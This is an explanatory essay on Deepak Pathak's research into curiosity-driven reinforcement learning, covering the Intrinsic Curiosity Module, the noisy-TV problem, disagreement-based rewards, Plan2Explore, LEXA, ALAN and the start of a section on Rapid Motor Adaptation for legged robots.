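# Deepak Pathak's argument for curiosity as a route to general agents

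## The argument against training agents on fixed goals

Deepak Pathak is a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Skild AI, which he co-founded to build one AI model that can control many kinds of robot. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The biography for his talk *Any Robot, Any Task, One Brain* lists artificial curiosity among the subjects he is known for.

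Pathak based his research on curiosity on the argument that AI agents generalize badly (they fail in situations their training did not cover) partly because people train each one for a single fixed task. He proposed letting an agent explore without a task first and giving it one afterwards. The argument belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

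### Rewards from outside and from within

A household robot might be trained to put a dirty mug in a dishwasher. Its policy, in this example a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose a movement from each camera image. A programmer might give the robot one point when the mug is in the rack and nothing otherwise. Training then changes the policy to make movements that led to a point more likely. This point is an extrinsic reward, which comes from outside the agent and is specific to one task.

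It is also a sparse reward. If the robot had only four possible movements and a single sequence of ten put the mug in the rack, random movement would succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the robot learns no more from a near miss than from a hopeless attempt. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the programmer adds points for intermediate steps, such as bringing the gripper nearer to the mug, grasping it and carrying it towards the rack. The robot now gets constant feedback, but a person had to design it, and most of that design is useless for folding towels.

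An intrinsic reward is computed by the agent itself, whatever the task. The robot could have a second network that predicts what will happen after each movement, and earn points whenever the prediction is wrong. The reward for opening a drawer would be large the first time and almost zero by the hundredth, so the robot would move on to something else. In Pathak's work, curiosity means a reward of this kind. He told Quanta Magazine that the term meant only a model that leads an agent to explore efficiently in the presence of noise.

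Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) add the two kinds of reward together in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. They define the reward at time $t$ as $r_t = r^i_t + r^e_t$, where $r^i_t$ is the intrinsic reward and $r^e_t$ the extrinsic reward, and train the policy to maximize the expected sum over time. In their setting, the extrinsic reward is almost always zero, and in some experiments it is zero throughout.

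### Artificial curiosity before 2017

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had published two versions of the idea more than 25 years earlier, in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018), on which Pathak was a joint first author, cites one version for rewarding an agent's prediction error and the other for rewarding improvement in its predictions.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a different effect from rewarding it for improvement when what it predicts is random. The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the example of an agent that watches passing cars and tries to guess the colour of the next one. Its guesses are nearly always wrong, so a reward for error would keep it at the roadside for ever. A reward for improvement would soon fall to zero, because the guesses never get better,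 and the agent would leave.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a researcher at the French national computer science institute Inria, had been building computational models of curiosity for over a decade when Pathak's first paper on it came out. MIT Technology Review credits him as a pioneer of inquisitive programs and robots. Other groups had rewarded agents for visiting rarely seen states, for gaining information about how their environment works, or for "empowerment", a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Pathak and his co-authors knew this literature. They chose prediction error over improvement in prediction because, as they wrote in 2017, nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

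In the 2017 paper, Pathak and colleagues claim the first demonstration of an agent that learned to navigate a 3D world and play a game directly from complex images without extrinsic reward. Pathak described his contribution more broadly in a later talk. Sitaker (2021), who heard it, reports in *Designing curiosity and dreaming into optimizing systems* that Pathak cited about a dozen earlier papers and said his own work was new in giving the agent no extrinsic goal at all. That is somewhat too broad because, as Burda and colleagues acknowledge, researchers in evolutionary computing had already dropped the objective in novelty search, a method that keeps whichever candidate behaves most differently from its predecessors.

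### From fixed goals to poor generalization

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Generalize via Self-Supervised Prediction*, Pathak complains that the AI systems of the time were "miserable at generalization", even though they could recognize objects, clean floors and sometimes beat people at complex games. He then asks whether optimizing towards fixed external goals might be hindering generalization instead of aiding it.

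The thesis poses this as a question, but the abstract MIT published for Pathak's March 2019 talk there states it as a diagnosis. According to the abstract, one fundamental reason for the failure is that agents start without any prior knowledge and "learn only towards a fixed goal". Pathak repeated the sentence at Carnegie Mellon in November 2020. The sentence combines two causes that need different remedies. A robot that lacks prior knowledge could get some from a large stock of videos, without curiosity, so only the second half of the sentence is an argument against fixed goals.

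Pathak's objection to fixed goals, as far as Sitaker's notes preserve it, was overfitting, in which a learning system fits the peculiarities of its training so closely that it fails on anything else. A robot that earns points only for reaching one mug in one kitchen has no reason to learn anything about kitchens that doesn't raise its score. It may learn to reach to the left of the sink, because the mug always stood there. Pathak suggested, qualifying the claim with a "maybe", that by withholding goals from an agent "you are making it not overfit to the task".

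Pulkit Agrawal, Pathak's co-author on the 2017 paper, makes a similar case in *Computational Sensorimotor Learning* (2018). He observes that the field has tried to optimize directly for hard problems such as chess and Go, then describes AI systems as brittle and contrasts them with human intelligence.

The positive half of the argument is based on how children behave. Pathak and colleagues (2017) describe a three-year-old who easily keeps herself busy on a playground, although college, a job and a house are too far off to provide any useful signal. In the talk that Sitaker heard, Pathak showed a photograph of a toddler in goggles with a toy plane and another of a young woman in front of a fighter jet. He asked whether the child knows what to do to become a pilot two decades later because she optimizes some reward and then runs "backprop all the way to her childhood". (Backpropagation is the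 procedure by which a neural network traces an error back to the connections that caused it.) His answer was "not quite". He cited the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik for the view that curiosity, not extrinsic goals, drives children. In an interview with the technology site Digital Trends, *Computer scientists develop AI that gets curious about its surroundings*, he added that babies who play without a goal learn "more generalizable skills", a claim his argument depends on.

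In the last step, people repurpose the agent's general-purpose skills for complex tasks. Pathak, speaking at Carnegie Mellon as a faculty candidate, said the agent acquires these skills in "a completely self-directed manner". The thesis lists robots that, after a period of exploration, found their way around offices, tied knots in rope and rearranged objects.

### How well the steps hold

The appeal to childhood is suggestive, but the evidence Pathak helped gather for it is thin. In *Curiouser and Curiouser*, Kosoy, Pathak, Gopnik and colleagues (2019) let children explore virtual mazes with and without goals. In their pilot data, the children explored readily and without prompting. Those who did better at free exploration also did better at finding a goal in a second maze, even when the experimenters had blocked the original path. This correlation does not show that exploring taught the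 children anything, since a child who is good at mazes would do well at both tasks.

Children also grow up with rewards. Sitaker remarks that they pursue food and their parents' approval, and the future pilot will eventually have to want to pass her flying exams. Evolution has also shaped what children find interesting over a very long time. Pathak later took some account of this in a research project that was to combine curiosity with changes on an evolutionary scale. GoodAI's *Solving generalization and making artificial intelligence curious* (2021) announced the project.

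Some scientists doubted that machine curiosity was close to human curiosity. Brenden Lake, who models human cognition at New York University, praised the 2017 result in MIT Technology Review but called the agent's curiosity "very egocentric", because the agent was curious only about things connected with its own actions. A slide credited to Gopnik in the 2025 course lecture *Devel Perspective I* has a blunter assessment of reinforcement learning with intrinsic rewards in general: "Does not seem to work in practice (yet?)." The assessment carries some weight because it comes from the psychologist whose work Pathak cited, although it is one line on a slide.

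The claim about overfitting is harder to judge, because the early experiments did not isolate it. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues found that an agent which had first explored out of curiosity learned a later task faster than one that started from nothing. This supports the claim that an agent can reuse what it learns through curiosity. To show that fixed goals do harm, they would also have needed to test an agent that had spent the same earlier period pursuing some other goal, and they did not report one. They also found that an agent that had learned Super Mario Bros. without any goal did badly when they moved it, without further training, to a level with a different overall appearance. An agent trained without a goal can therefore still overfit to how its environment looks, even though it may avoid overfitting to a task.

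More recent evidence favours adding curiosity to a goal, a weaker thesis than Pathak's. *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), a chart that the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) adapted from work by Tinker and colleagues, compares robots that had goals throughout. They learned to carry out instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell" significantly faster when they were also rewarded for satisfying their curiosity.

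### Three problems with rewards

Pathak's argument against fixed goals overlaps with a more practical argument about the rewards used to express those goals. Rewards can be laborious to design, too sparse to learn from, or wrong.

Burda and colleagues open their 2018 paper by objecting to the effort that reward design takes. They call designing a well-shaped reward "a notoriously challenging engineering problem" and argue that nobody can hand-design one for every environment. Vitchyr Pong, another Berkeley doctoral student, makes the same objection in *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse*, calling this manual work a primary bottleneck because people must repeat it for every task.

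Pathak told Quanta Magazine that in 2016 he was interested in the sparse-reward problem and had not set out to model curiosity. The 2017 paper explains that an agent with a sparse reward improves only if it reaches the goal, and that hoping to reach it by chance is futile in all but the simplest environments. Shaping the reward would help, but the paper argues that in many real settings nobody can construct a shaped reward.

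A misspecified reward causes a different problem, because the agent can learn from it but learns the wrong behavior. If the mug robot earns points for every second it holds the mug near the rack, the best policy is to hold it there and never let go. Pathak's thesis abstract, his talk abstracts and the 2017 and 2018 papers contain no general discussion of this problem.

Curiosity can itself be a faulty reward, because the designers want exploration but reward surprise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Each new picture was unpredictable, so it earned the agent a reward. The agent's progress towards the goal of the maze slowed drastically, though in long runs it sometimes still learned to reach the goal. Google's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the behaviour to procrastination.

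### Whether curiosity only postpones the goal

The television example suggests an objection to the whole programme, because it shows that curiosity is itself a reward that somebody designed. Pathak and colleagues had to decide what an agent should be curious about. They wanted it to attend to whatever it could control and whatever could affect it, such as a car with another driver, and to ignore leaves moving in the breeze. That suits a delivery robot, but a robot for studying trees would need a different reward.

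Someone also still has to specify a curious agent's task, whether by a reward or, as in Pathak's later work, by a video. After a month of free play the household robot may be able to open drawers and lift mugs, but it has no reason to prefer a mug in the dishwasher to a mug in pieces on the floor. Curiosity may even favour the pieces, because they are harder to predict. Burda and colleagues accept that people often want an agent to do a particular task and usually convey it through an extrinsic reward. They describe their wider aim as using environments without engineered rewards "to improve performance on a task of interest".

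The best reply is that specifying the goals later takes less work. Engineers who use shaping must write a hundred detailed rewards for a hundred chores. With curiosity, they write one general objective and then state a hundred outcomes, each of which may need only a single point at the end. Agents can learn from so sparse a reward because the general objective makes them explore. In the 2018 maze without the television, agents with the curiosity objective found the goal, while agents with only the final reward never did. Burda and colleagues ran essentially the same curiosity objective in 54 environments.

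This answers the complaint about cost and much of the one about sparsity. It might help a little with misspecification, since an agent has fewer points to exploit when the reward gives none for intermediate steps, but a robot can still get the mug into the rack by sweeping the plates out of the way. A single objective used in every environment also has the same faults in all of them. Burda and colleagues suspected that curiosity matched the score in many video games because game designers lay out their levels to reward novelty, but people don't lay out kitchens that way.

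Whether a robot needs curiosity depends on its job. Trevor Darrell, one of Pathak's doctoral advisers, told Quanta Magazine that a robot that carries cargo along a painted line needs no curiosity, because engineers can give it a perfect reward function in advance. He thought a search-and-rescue robot did need it, because nobody can model a disaster site beforehand, so the robot has to learn there what its actions do.

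## Experiments with agents that had only curiosity, 2017–2018

In 2017, Pathak and his co-authors introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) as a way to reward an agent that has no goals. ICM is a set of small neural networks that learn alongside the agent's policy and reward it when they fail to predict the effects of its actions. They tested it in two video games. In 2018, Pathak and researchers at OpenAI tested the same kind of curiosity in 54 environments.

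### How the Intrinsic Curiosity Module works

The simplest way to measure surprise is to have a network predict the agent's next image and add up the pixel errors. This fails on the moving leaves that Pathak and colleagues wanted an agent to ignore. No network can predict where a breeze will move every leaf by the next frame, so the error would stay high and the agent would watch the leaves forever.

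ICM instead predicts features, a short list of numbers that a network called an encoder extracts from the image. Pathak and colleagues wanted the encoder to leave out the leaves without anyone having to label them. They trained it together with an inverse model, which receives the features from before and after an action and infers which action the agent took. The agent's record of its actions supplies the correct answer, so the training is self-supervised and needs no human labels. When the agent turns left, the walls shift across its view, so the encoder has to represent the walls for the inverse model to infer the action well. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help the inverse model, and the training gives the encoder no reason to represent them.

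A forward model then takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features. If $\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the actual features at the next step and $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ for the prediction, the intrinsic reward is

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2_2$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the scale. In words, the reward is half the sum of the squared errors, times $\eta$.

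The real lists had 288 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and an agent opens a door for the first time. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5), and the outcome is (0.8, 0.1). The errors are 0.6 and 0.4, their squares add up to 0.52, and the agent's reward is half of that, 0.26. The forward model also trains on these errors, so its predictions improve each time the agent opens the door. Once it predicts (0.75, 0.15), the reward for opening the door is only 0.0025, about a hundredth of the first reward, and the agent does better to go somewhere else.

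The inverse model may discard too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover a car driven by someone else, but such a car doesn't help the model infer the action the agent has just taken, so training does little to make the encoder represent it. Burda and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that such features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

### The Doom maze

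The first test used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt ended after 2,100 time steps. This agent had a goal as well as curiosity, so the experiment tested whether curiosity helps an agent learn when rewards are sparse.

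When the agent started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 0%, while A3C with ICM scored 100%. An earlier method that rewards an agent for gaining information about its environment averaged 46%. From a room about 350 steps away, neither A3C alone nor a version of curiosity that predicted pixels ever succeeded. A3C with ICM achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times, so this was two runs out of three, and a different result in one run would have changed it to one or three.

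They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents found the vest, so adding an arbitrary extra reward was not enough.

In another test, similar to the leaves example, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and started the agent at the middle distance. The pixel-predicting version, which had managed this task without the noise, struggled. ICM coped well, though the paper's text reports a perfect score and the graph's caption reports success "most of the times".

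Pathak and his colleagues then removed the reward for reaching the vest altogether. The agent still learned to follow corridors and move from room to room, and it crossed the whole map many times. An agent that moved at random often got stuck against a wall.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues reproduced the results with the vest and then tried ICM in mazes whose layout and wall textures changed with every attempt. Without any task reward, the ICM agent scored 72 on a measure of the area it covered. An agent with the same learning algorithm and no reward of any kind scored 191. The ICM agent had taken to firing its gun, which changed the picture in front of it, until it ran out of ammunition. Without the gun, it did barely better and tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues were promoting a rival method,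 but their version of ICM had matched the published results on a fixed map in Doom, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain why it explored the changing mazes poorly.

### Mario without a score

In Super Mario Bros., the agent had only curiosity from the start. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies, though it received no reward for killing or dodging them. Pathak and colleagues suggest that curiosity favored survival because an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game.

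A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent. Jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that has never made the jump has no information that anything lies beyond. Curiosity was supposed to supply a reward where the environment supplied none, but the agent had to cross the pit before it could get any more reward from curiosity, so it faced a sparse-reward problem again.

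To test whether the agent had learned general skills or had memorized the level, Pathak and colleagues then measured how far it travelled on two later levels, with and without further training. All training used curiosity alone. The table gives the mean distance and the standard error.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 ± 4.2 | 319.3 ± 9.7 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 ± 37.9 | 97.5 ± 17.4 |
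| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 ± 22.5 | 11.8 ± 3.3 |
| New level only, longer | 455.5 ± 33.4 (3.5 million) | 42.2 ± 6.4 (5 million) |

The best evidence for general skills is the distance of 319 on Level 3, reached by an agent that had never seen the level. It went more than seven times as far as an agent that had trained there for 5 million iterations. But when the first agent continued its training on Level 3, its distance fell to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that it reached a point it could not pass, when it could already predict everything before that point. With almost no reward left to learn from, its policy slowly degenerated, which they compare to boredom. This makes it harder to use curiosity as preparation for later tasks, because too much curiosity-driven training can destroy the skills it produced.

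On Level 2, which looks different, the agent needed the extra training to make progress. Pathak and colleagues conclude that it then did better than an agent that had trained for longer than the first agent's two stages combined, but only on Level 2. The mean distances differ by about 10, and both have standard errors above 30, so the table does not establish a gain. It does suggest that practice on Level 1 was roughly as useful as the same amount of practice on Level 2, which is a form of transfer.

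### Fifty-four environments

In the 2018 study, agents learned from curiosity alone, with no extrinsic reward, in every environment except two 3D mazes, where they also earned a point for reaching a goal. The other environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, and two simulated physical tasks (juggling balls and controlling a four-legged "ant").

Burda and colleagues also hid the end-of-game signal from the agent. A prediction error is never negative, so an agent that knows its rewards will stop at death has a reason to stay alive, whether or not it is curious. In a game such as Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, staying alive is enough for a high score. Without the signal, death returned the agent to the start of the game. Agents still avoided dying because, as The Economist reported at the time, they had seen the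 start often enough to predict it well. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected the signal's effect. The criticism seems to apply to the 2017 Mario agent, which received no further reward once it had died.

With features from an inverse model, the curious agent scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, though the appendix gives about 71% for most of the training. Beating a random player is a low standard, but the agent never received the score as a reward, and in some games it scored nearly as high as agents that did.

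In Mario the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues had trained it for far longer than the 2017 agent and with a different learning algorithm. They also ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of their usual 128. They concluded that a purely curious agent would improve as the underlying algorithm improved.

The inverse model mattered less than the 2017 paper had suggested. Burda and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a network that had fixed random connections. Agents with these random features beat random play in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents with learned features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Random features have the advantage of staying the same while the forward model learns to predict them, and Atari images may be simple enough for random features to preserve the important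 information. Learned features did better when an agent moved from a daytime level of Mario to a night-time one, where random features gave no benefit.

### Why curiosity earned points

In Breakout, the curious agent collected points as a by-product, because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks that is harder to predict. In Bowling, it outscored agents that had trained on a simplified form of the score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* explains that this probably happened because the scoreboard flashes after a strike, and the flashing is hard to predict.

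In other games, following curiosity did not serve the game's objective. In Pong, the agent tried to prolong the game against the computer instead of winning it. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator running the game. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues attribute the successes to game designers rewarding novelty, and they extend this explanation to architects, urban planners and gardeners, although they tested no environments of that kind. If they are right, the Atari result depends partly on how Atari games are made. Designers set up the games so that progress brings new sights, which is a kind of reward design done in advance for an agent that seeks new sights.

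Some later evidence fits this explanation. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared seven agents on three Atari games and Minecraft. They calculated how varied each agent's observations were, a measure related to curiosity. Variety correlated at 0.54 with the game's reward and at 0.89 with similarity to human players. People who play these games apparently see much of what a novelty-seeking agent sees, as one would expect if the games were designed for curious players. But the second correlation may be partly an artefact. Matusch and colleagues measured similarity by the overlap between the screens agents and people reached, and an agent that reaches more screens has more chances to overlap.

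Even if curiosity alone earns a good score, it may not improve an agent that is already rewarded for its score. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several exploration rewards, including ICM, to one strong Atari agent. On games where exploration is easy, ICM matched taking occasional random actions but never beat it. The exploration rewards helped in Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for its sparse rewards, but made no visible difference on most of the other hard games. Burda and colleagues had run a similar small trial on five games with sparse rewards. They reported an improvement in four, but wrote in the appendix that they saw no large difference.

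### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues built the maze with the television to test the most serious weakness they identified, the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to randomness that it can never learn to predict. The researchers had not seen this problem in their games, so they designed the maze to produce it by letting the agent change the channel. The television slowed both agents with learned features and agents with random features.

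The learned features had apparently passed a similar test in 2017, when white noise covered 40% of the view. That noise flickered whatever the agent did, so it held no information about the agent's actions and the encoder could ignore it. This time, the agent held the remote control. A change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, and to recognize that action, the inverse model needs features that register what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, which is random.

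A coin gives the simplest case. Suppose the agent has an action that tosses a fair coin, and a single feature records the result as 0 for tails or 1 for heads. The encoder has to keep this feature, because a change from 0 to 1 shows that the agent tossed the coin. If the forward model predicts a value $p$, then with $\eta = 1$ the average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2\right]$$

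This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where the prediction is wrong by 0.5 on every toss and the reward is 0.125. No amount of training can reduce it further. The door in the earlier example gave a reward of 0.26 the first time and 0.0025 once the forward model had learned it. Three tosses of the coin therefore give more reward than the first opening of the door, and once the model has learned the door, each toss gives fifty times as much reward as each opening.

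The intrinsic reward is therefore misspecified. Its designers wanted the agent to learn, but the reward matches that goal only while practice reduces the error. An agent that tosses the coin all day has found the best policy for the reward it was given. The Economist's example of a robot that repeatedly throws itself down the stairs, because each fall is hard to predict, shows how the same fault might cause harm outside a simulation.

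Randomness is only one source of prediction error that more training cannot remove. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, distinguish the useful kind of error, which comes from having seen too few examples, from errors caused by chance, missing information or a network too limited for its task. An agent can therefore get stuck on something regular that its forward model is too weak to learn. To avoid these problems, they trained a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network given the same image. That output involves no randomness, and OpenAI described the method as immune to the noisy TV problem.

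Later tests did not support the claim of immunity to noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, used a simulated car in a valley and measured what share of the car's possible positions and speeds each agent reached. They then added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0% for the fixed-network method and from 90.9% to 12.8% for the 2017 design, which used curiosity with inverse-model features.

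Pathak's next remedy was to reward disagreement among several forward models. Hou and colleagues instead rewarded improvement in a model's predictions, an option that Pathak and his co-authors had set aside in 2017 as computationally infeasible. Their agent reached 67.0% coverage with the noise, the best of the seven methods they compared, but only 76.5% without it, well below the 2017 design. They call robust exploration near noisy televisions an open problem. Researchers were still working on it in 2026, when *Curiosity-Critic* reported tests of a new curiosity reward in a grid world half filled with unpredictable screens.

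## From curious agents to robots trained in simulation, 2019–2023

From 2019 to 2023, Pathak pursued two ways of making robots generalize. In one, he and his co-authors changed the curiosity reward so that an agent could not keep earning it from randomness, then extended the work on curious agents from video games to robot arms. In the other, they trained legged robots in simulation with a detailed, hand-designed reward. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Pathak, Deepak*, includes 2021 papers of both kinds, one on agents that discover their own goals and another on the gaits of legged robots.

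### Rewarding disagreement instead of error

An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module gets stuck at a noisy television because its forward model never learns to predict the next picture. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models instead of one. Each started from different random settings and trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. All five predict the outcome of an action, and the agent's reward is the variance of their predictions:

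$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lVert f_k(x_t,a_t)-\bar{f}(x_t,a_t)\rVert^2_2$$

Here $f_k(x_t,a_t)$ is model $k$'s prediction of what follows action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average of the five predictions. The actual outcome does not appear in the formula and is used only to train the models.

In the coin example, with tails as 0 and heads as 1, the five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after a few tosses, because each has trained on a different sample of them. The variance is 0.08, so the agent has a reason to keep tossing. With more tosses, all the models settle on the average result, 0.5, and the reward falls to zero. A reward based on prediction error would stay at 0.125.

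Pathak and his co-authors first checked this on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher after a 1 even at the end of training, but the disagreement reward fell almost to zero in both cases. In the maze that Burda and colleagues had built, the two rewards worked about equally well without the television, and disagreement worked better with it. Disagreement also did better in Atari games that repeated the agent's previous action half the time instead of carrying out the new one.

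Pathak and his coauthors also worried about things that are regular but too hard to predict, such as the movement of each key in a bunch that a robot picks up. They expected the models to agree on an average there too, but their noisy tests all used randomness, so they did not test that expectation.

The new reward also made learning fast enough for a physical robot. A reward for prediction error depends on what the world does next, so the agent has to find rewarding actions by trial and error. A computer can calculate disagreement, and how a small change in the action would alter it, before the agent acts, so training can adjust the policy directly towards actions on which the models disagree. Pathak and his co-authors could do this only over short horizons, because long-range prediction from images was too unreliable.

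They tried it on a Sawyer robot arm with three objects on a table. The arm chose among about 1.6 million combinations of position, angle and whether to push or grasp. It learned to touch the objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts. With objects not used in training, about 67% of its actions touched one, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on the older curiosity reward.

The policy trained on the older reward had also learned by the slower trial-and-error method, so the 1% figure is not a fair measure of that reward. With the same disagreement reward, the direct method learned about ten times as fast as trial and error in a simulated version of the task. The robot had learned only to touch things, which is much simpler than putting a mug in a dishwasher.

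### Exploration first, task afterwards

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, a method designed to make exploration useful for later tasks. Its agent learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short description and predicts how each action will change it. The agent can then practise on imagined sequences of events without moving. An agent with the 2017 reward discovers that a place is surprising only after visiting it, by which time it is less surprising. Plan2Explore instead plans a route to places where it expects the predictions of its five models to differ.

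The agent learned the world model without any task reward. The researchers then supplied a reward function for each task, which the system used to score the stored experience and train a policy inside the world model. On 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged body walk, the agent explored for 3.5 million steps, or 3,500 episodes, and then attempted each task with no practice. It averaged 564 points, against 489 for a version with the older curiosity reward and 342 for random exploration. Dreamer, an agent that had received the task's reward throughout, averaged 695. Sekar and colleagues describe their agent as almost matching Dreamer, which is generous given that it averaged 81% of Dreamer's score. On one four-legged walking task, it scored 183 points to Dreamer's 921. After exploring for 1,000 episodes and practicing each task for 150, Sekar's agent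 reached 92% of Dreamer's average over eight tasks.

Sekar and colleagues also compared exploring freely with spending the same period on some other goal, a comparison that was missing in 2017. They let Dreamer collect experience while it learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward and on flipping in each direction. It did about as badly as an agent that had explored at random, while Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks. This is direct evidence for Pathak's claim that a fixed goal can harm generalization. However, the evidence comes from only one simulated body, and they did not test an agent trained on a variety of goals, which might also have gathered the experience needed for the new tasks.

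Plan2Explore still needs a reward function for every task. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) object that writing one takes time and domain knowledge, requires access to the positions of objects, and is prone to human error. Their agent, LEXA, is instead given a picture of the desired result. It has two policies that share a world model: an explorer, which seeks situations where its models' predictions disagree, and an achiever, which practises recreating scenes the agent has seen. A user who wants a cabinet open supplies an image of the open cabinet, and the achiever tries to open it with no further training.

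The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the picture, and this measure is itself a reward that somebody chose. Mendonca and colleagues first measured the similarity between the model's descriptions of the two scenes. This suited tasks in which a robot had to strike a pose, but with objects present the achiever tended to match the position of the arm, which is easy to move, and ignore the objects. This is reward misspecification in an agent with no designed task reward. Mendonca and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate how many time steps separate two scenes. An arm can change position in a few steps, so a closed cabinet now counted for more than a misplaced arm. The change raised success from 6% to 37.5% in a simulated kitchen, where the best earlier method scored under 1%, and from 46% to 69% in a task with two blocks and two bins, where the best earlier method scored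 35%.

Training ran entirely in simulation and took two to five days on a single graphics processor. Mendonca and colleagues left real-world tests and easier ways of specifying goals, such as ordinary language, to future work. Other researchers developed the exploration method further. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) changed how the agent picks its practice goals but kept the disagreement reward, and *Dr. Strategy* (2024) used disagreement in the LEXA variant it tested.

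### Curiosity in a play kitchen

Days of practice are easy to run in simulation, but a physical arm is slow and its objects fall on the floor. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023), in *ALAN*, found a further problem when they ran LEXA on a real Franka arm in two play kitchens. The arm filled much of the camera image, so the agent spent its time collecting data about the arm. In the knife task, its data included no instance of the knife being picked up.

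ALAN changed what the agent was curious about. It removes the robot from each image with a trained segmentation network, then measures how much the rest of the scene has changed since the attempt began. The agent gets reward for causing change and for disagreement among models that predict the change, so it gets almost none for moving an arm through empty air.

ALAN explored each object for roughly 100 to 150 attempts of 20 time steps, with no task reward. The researchers then gave it a goal image. It found the recorded attempt that came closest to that goal, refined the movements and carried them out. The table shows the share of ten trials in which each method succeeded.

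| Method | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for change only | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| ALAN (change and disagreement) | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Adding disagreement to the reward improved results with the knife, which takes precise control. The top shelf needed less precision, and rewarding change alone worked as well there, to within one trial.

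People contributed a good deal to these results. An object detector located the objects, the researchers chose which one the arm should start near, and a person stepped in when something fell out of reach. The reward also reflects a human judgement that moving objects is what matters in a kitchen. A robot that needed to look inside a cupboard without disturbing anything would need a different reward. ALAN learned from a few thousand time steps where Plan2Explore had used millions, but on a much narrower problem and with this help.

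### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Even 150 attempts would be too many for a robot that falls over each time it fails. In *RMA*, Pathak and his colleagues (Kumar, Fu et al., 2021) argue that a legged robot on unfamiliar rocks may have no safe way to collect even a few minutes of data. It has to adjust within a fraction of a second. They trained both the walking and the adjusting in simulation, then ran the result on a physical robot, an approach called sim-to-real. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), has two stages.

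In the first stage, a policy learns to walk in a simulator, using information that a real robot would not have. This information is 17 numbers that describe the load on the robot's back and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the height of the terrain. A small network, the encoder, compresses them into eight numbers, which Kumar and colleagues call the extrinsics. The policy receives the extrinsics, its previous action and 30 measurements of the body, such as joint angles and which feet are touching the ground. It outputs a target position for each joint. The encoder and policy train together by reinforcement learning on uneven ground, with varying friction, load and motor strength.

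A robot outdoors cannot measure the friction of mud directly, but it can sense the effects. If a leg slides further than the policy commanded, the ground is probably slippery. In the second stage, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the extrinsics from the last half-second of movements and commands. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator supplies the correct values. During this training, Kumar and colleagues let the policy walk using the module's own estimates, including the bad early ones. The module would not have learned what to do after a stumble from examples of good walking alone.

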